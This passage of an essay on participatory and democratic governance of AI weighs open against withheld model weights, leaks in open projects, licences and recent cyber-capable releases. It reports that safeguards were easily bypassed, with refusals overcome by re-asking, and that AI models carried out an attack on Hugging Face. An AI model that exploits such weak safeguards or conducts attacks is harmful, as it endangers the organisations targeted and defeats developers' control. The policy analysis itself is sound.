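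Garrido-Merchán also argues that sharing only one resource is fragile. A community may govern its data well and still depend on a company's computers, or share computers and then lose control of the finished model. A durable commons would have to cover several of these resources. It would also need a way to deal with companies that profit from shared work but contribute little. Most projects currently have no milder option than excluding them.

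Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM, the paper's leading example of a collectively built model, strongly for letting participants make the rules. That rating is hard to reconcile with Linåker and colleagues' report that Hugging Face had the final say. Their account deserves more weight on this point because it draws on interviews, including one with someone from BigScience, while the rating is a qualitative judgement based on published work. BLOOM remains a good example of public computing supporting an open project, but it is a much weaker example of self-government.

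It is also uncertain how well Ostrom's findings transfer to projects like BigScience. Villagers who share an irrigation system may depend on it all their lives, and have years to learn who keeps the rules. BigScience lasted about a year and a half, and its volunteers could leave whenever they liked. An elected computing board might suit universities that expect to use the same machine for a decade better than it would suit a temporary project. It also would not have ended BigScience's dependence on Hugging Face, which supplied staff as well as access to the machine.

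Smith and colleagues show that the demand for shared control comes from more than one theorist. They report on a workshop, with 75 people registered, where participants imagined the world they wanted in ten years and worked out how to get there. Their proposals included public computing infrastructure, long-term funding, payment for contributors and governance that gives communities "real decision-making power" instead of token consultation. Some groups treated openness as the main route to collective control, while others thought its value depended on who builds and governs the systems.

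The organisers avoided pushing for consensus because they believed that it can suppress minority views. The results are therefore useful as a list of proposals and disagreements, but not as evidence that any proposal would work. More than half of the participants were academics and most were based in the United States, so the proposals for distributing power more widely came from a rather narrow group.

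## What participation changes in the dispute over openness and secrecy

The dispute over openness in AI is mostly about whether to publish what a project makes. Even a collaborative that owned its computers and elected its leaders would have to decide this. Participation affects who gets a say in the decision and how many people know about a dangerous discovery before anyone has decided what to do with it.

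### The arguments for publishing and withholding

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, give the usual arguments for publishing a model. Outsiders can check it for flaws that its developer missed. Anyone can adapt it to a new purpose without paying for the original training, and a handful of companies lose some of their control over the technology. Some safety research also depends on the weights, because researchers can test a model's answers over the internet but need almost complete access to study what happens inside it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds some practical benefits. Organisations can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending private data to its developer, and the developer can't later change or withdraw their copy.

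People who favor withholding models argue that many abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A model that finds security flaws for a hospital's IT staff can also find them for a criminal. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses those options once it publishes the weights, because people can then remove the safeguards from their copies, train the model to do harmful things and ignore any corrected version.

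Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, since outsiders who find a bug can help fix it. Seger and colleagues expect this advantage to shift towards attackers as AI models improve, because flaws in a model are harder to study and fix. They claimed that some later models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, but did not claim this about the models of 2023.

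### Open weights and hacking in 2026

Three years later, the clearest test of that prediction is in cybersecurity. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before it. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so the result may not apply to a well-guarded company. Safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused a task, but they overcame its refusals by asking again.

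In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, went further and could build complete attacks on software flaws by itself. Anthropic had first reported this ability in its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic, which published the post, competes with Z.ai and had reason to defend its decision to restrict Mythos, but a US government testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

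*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, as observing that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

*How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) argues after the July attack on Hugging Face that closed models "aren't inherently safer". OpenAI's models carried out that attack, so it is good evidence that a developer can lose control of a model it has never released, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether criminals should have the weights. Open models may also need more supervision when they work as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety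 Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they did worst in a new comparison of agents' safety.

### Access without participation, and participation without access

Nearly all of this evidence is about access to weights. Outsiders can infer little about a project's process from its policy on weights, because open and closed processes both exist among projects that release their weights and among those that don't.

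| | Outsiders can take part | The developer works mostly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | EleutherAI's language models (as of 2022) | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) |
| The developer keeps the weights | Anthropic's public-input constitution experiment (2023) | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |

EleutherAI fits its cell best. Phang and colleagues describe a chat server that anyone could join, with no formal membership and only a few private channels, for administration and moderation. Members started their own projects and could then ask for some of the community's computing power. The resulting models were public, and GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest publicly available English language model when it came out.

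Kimi K3.1 Pro is open in a narrower sense. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched it in October 2026 as an open-weight model and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* lists the training data and methods of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as undisclosed. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the K3 weights came with a restrictive licence. People can run such a model without knowing much about how Moonshot made it.

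In the 2023 experiment, Anthropic asked members of the American public to propose and vote on principles for a model, then trained one on the results. The participants influenced the model's rules, but the company designed the exercise and kept the weights. Sloane and colleagues would probably call this consultation, so it fits only partly in the left-hand column.

Mythos is also only partly closed. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release. Selected organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing and used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This gated access made them users of the model rather than participants in its development.

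Participation fits least well with closed weights, possibly because volunteers who give months to a model usually expect to be able to use it afterwards.

### Would the public choose openness?

Outsiders with real power might still vote to keep a model closed. An earlier paper, *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), separates four things people mean by "democratising" AI: more people using it, helping develop it, sharing in the profits, or influencing its governance, meaning decisions about how and by whom AI is used, built and shared. The first three give people more access to something, while governance is how a society decides how much access to allow.

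Democracies often restrict technology, for example by controlling some medicines and signing treaties on nuclear weapons. The paper's AI example is a drug-discovery system that someone could repurpose to discover poisons. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers need to run such a system, and everyone else can benefit from the medicines without access to it. If the public chose to limit access in this way, publishing the system in the name of democracy would override that choice. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other three kinds of democratization.

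Their later paper covers what publishing a model does for each kind. Publishing helps development most, since programmers can modify what they download. Seger and colleagues judge that it helps governance least. When a company publishes a model, a nurse or a bus driver gains no say over how companies build AI.

This strongly supports the main point of *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, that openness should mean more than downloads. *Democratising AI* uses BigScience as an example of how coordination and funding can bring more people into development. But this support does not extend to the claim by Ding and her co-authors that the three communities show how collaborations can "democratize" open AI. In Seger's terms, the communities mostly democratise development. Their members chose themselves, and Seger and colleagues warn that decisions by self-selected participants have only a weak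 claim to democratic legitimacy. Even if BigScience's volunteers had voted unanimously to publish something dangerous, people outside the project could reasonably have questioned their right to make that decision.

The alternative in *Democratising AI* is representative deliberation, in which organisers choose a group by lottery to mirror the affected population and give it time with experts. Such a group can speak for the public better than BigScience could, but it would know much less about language models than volunteers who had spent a year building one, and it would probably meet for only a few weekends. The assembly could decide which risks are acceptable, while the volunteers work out what a particular model can do. Ding moved closer to this position in 2023 by including affected and historically marginalised groups among the people who should help define "better" AI.

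The argument also applies to closed companies. The public might choose either to restrict a model or to publish it, so a company that withholds a model without asking anyone is no more democratic than one that releases it without asking.

### Keeping a secret in an open project

The debate about release usually assumes that a developer finishes a model, tests it and then decides whether to release it. In an open process, people learn about the model long before that decision. Suppose a volunteer testing a code model finds a way to make it write working malware and posts the method in a public channel to ask what went wrong. Hundreds of people may have read it by the time the project's leaders meet to discuss whether to withhold it.

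EleutherAI recognised this problem in 2022. Phang and colleagues write that the community thought seriously about releasing its major models but could not "apply similar scrutiny to all discussion", and relied on its members' norms instead. Two features they praise elsewhere make the problem worse. Members felt free to share half-tested ideas, and newcomers could catch up by searching old messages, which a malicious reader could do just as easily. Outsiders also had many chances to publish the community's findings without credit. EleutherAI accepted that risk because it thought the benefits were larger. This was a reasonable decision about credit, but the same decision might be a poor one if the discussions concerned a weapon.

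When a project tries to keep something private, a leak becomes more likely the more people know about it. Suppose everyone in a project learns the same secret, and each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year. The probability that none of *n* people leaks it is then 0.999 to the power *n*. That is 98% for 20 people and 51% for 675, the number of people in BigCode.

The 0.1% is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance were 0.01%, a group of 675 would have a 93% chance of keeping the secret. The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, independently of everyone else. But a hacker who broke into a shared chat workspace could get the secret from the whole group at once, and members who disliked a decision might encourage one another to speak out.

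The calculation is the same for volunteers and employees. A company that told 675 employees a secret would face the same odds of a leak if they were equally discreet, although employees have a salary to lose. An open project could protect itself by telling only 20 people. BigCode already had a place to do this, because three of its 48 Slack channels belonged to the steering committee. But the other 655 participants would then have no say in what happened to the secret.

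Secrets also get out in ways that have little to do with a project's own members. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA only to researchers and others it had approved, and about a week later they were on a public file-sharing network. *Democratising AI*, published the same year, also describes how Google Research published a technique for imitating an image style but withheld the code because it feared misuse. Someone rebuilt the technique in 11 days and released the code. A restriction may therefore delay access only briefly, and Seger and colleagues advise judging it by its likely effect rather than its intention.

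### What BigCode held back

Participants can also decide to restrict access, as BigCode did with some of its data. Its maintainers decide case by case which researchers can access the 12,000 code samples in which crowd workers marked private information. The project's stewards also did not share the raw download from GitHub, whose size Hughes and colleagues give as 102 terabytes in one place and 92 in another. Anyone who accepted the terms of use could download the 6.4 terabytes of filtered code.

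The gate mainly protects the labels showing where the secrets are, because the samples themselves came from The Stack, which was already public. All the crowd workers had also seen samples while labelling them. BigCode could hardly have avoided this, because it needed people to look at private information to build a tool that removes it.

BigCode's licences are a weaker kind of restriction. The OpenRAIL licence for its first model, SantaCoder, forbids uses such as generating malware. StarCoder's licence also restricts use, and anyone who shares the model or a modified version must pass on the same or similar restrictions. These terms probably discourage careless or commercial misuse, and a company with lawyers has good reason to comply. There is little reason to expect them to stop deliberate attackers. Someone willing to hack a hospital is unlikely to worry about violating a licence, and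 BigCode cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Hughes and colleagues describe no system for catching violations and no case of enforcement.

### Who decided on the recent releases?

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. Seger and colleagues recount that Stability AI did this after users easily disabled the safety filter on its first Stable Diffusion image model. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute studied this method for open-weight language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). It suits open weights because users have no filter to switch off, although someone with enough data and skill could still try to train the model on the missing material.

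Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this had only a limited effect on the model's hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with the material solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the other version's improvement over Kimi K3.

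According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts were sufficient by that standard, since Moonshot reported 85.7% for DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash and higher figures for the best closed models. But this standard is lenient. If every developer may publish whatever is slightly less dangerous than the best existing model, publicly available abilities will keep rising just behind those of the leading models.

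Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. That licence lists no forbidden uses, so Z.ai placed fewer conditions on a powerful hacking model than BigCode had placed on a much weaker one. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen.

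Anthropic also appealed to the needs of defenders, but concluded that a small, selected group should have Mythos first. In both cases the company chose its partners and made the decision, and according to the published accounts, the small teams and software maintainers whose interests were at stake had no vote. Moonshot's cuts also appear to have been the company's decision. Of these cases, BigCode involved outsiders the most in its restrictions, through its working group on law and ethics.

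Governments may make some of these decisions instead of developers. ChinaTechNews reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that find vulnerabilities, and invited public comment on the draft. A consultation lets outsiders object formally, though the government need not act on their objections.

One way to combine participation with secrecy is to agree on the rules before there is anything to keep secret. Seger and colleagues want developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to set detailed standards for releasing each part of a model, and suggest citizens' assemblies or democratically selected boards for major decisions about access. Hundreds of people could debate how much hacking ability should stop a model's release, and none of them would need to see a working attack. A small group would then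 test each model against the rule. Everyone else would have to trust that group's results, so they would be wise to insist on choosing some of the testers.
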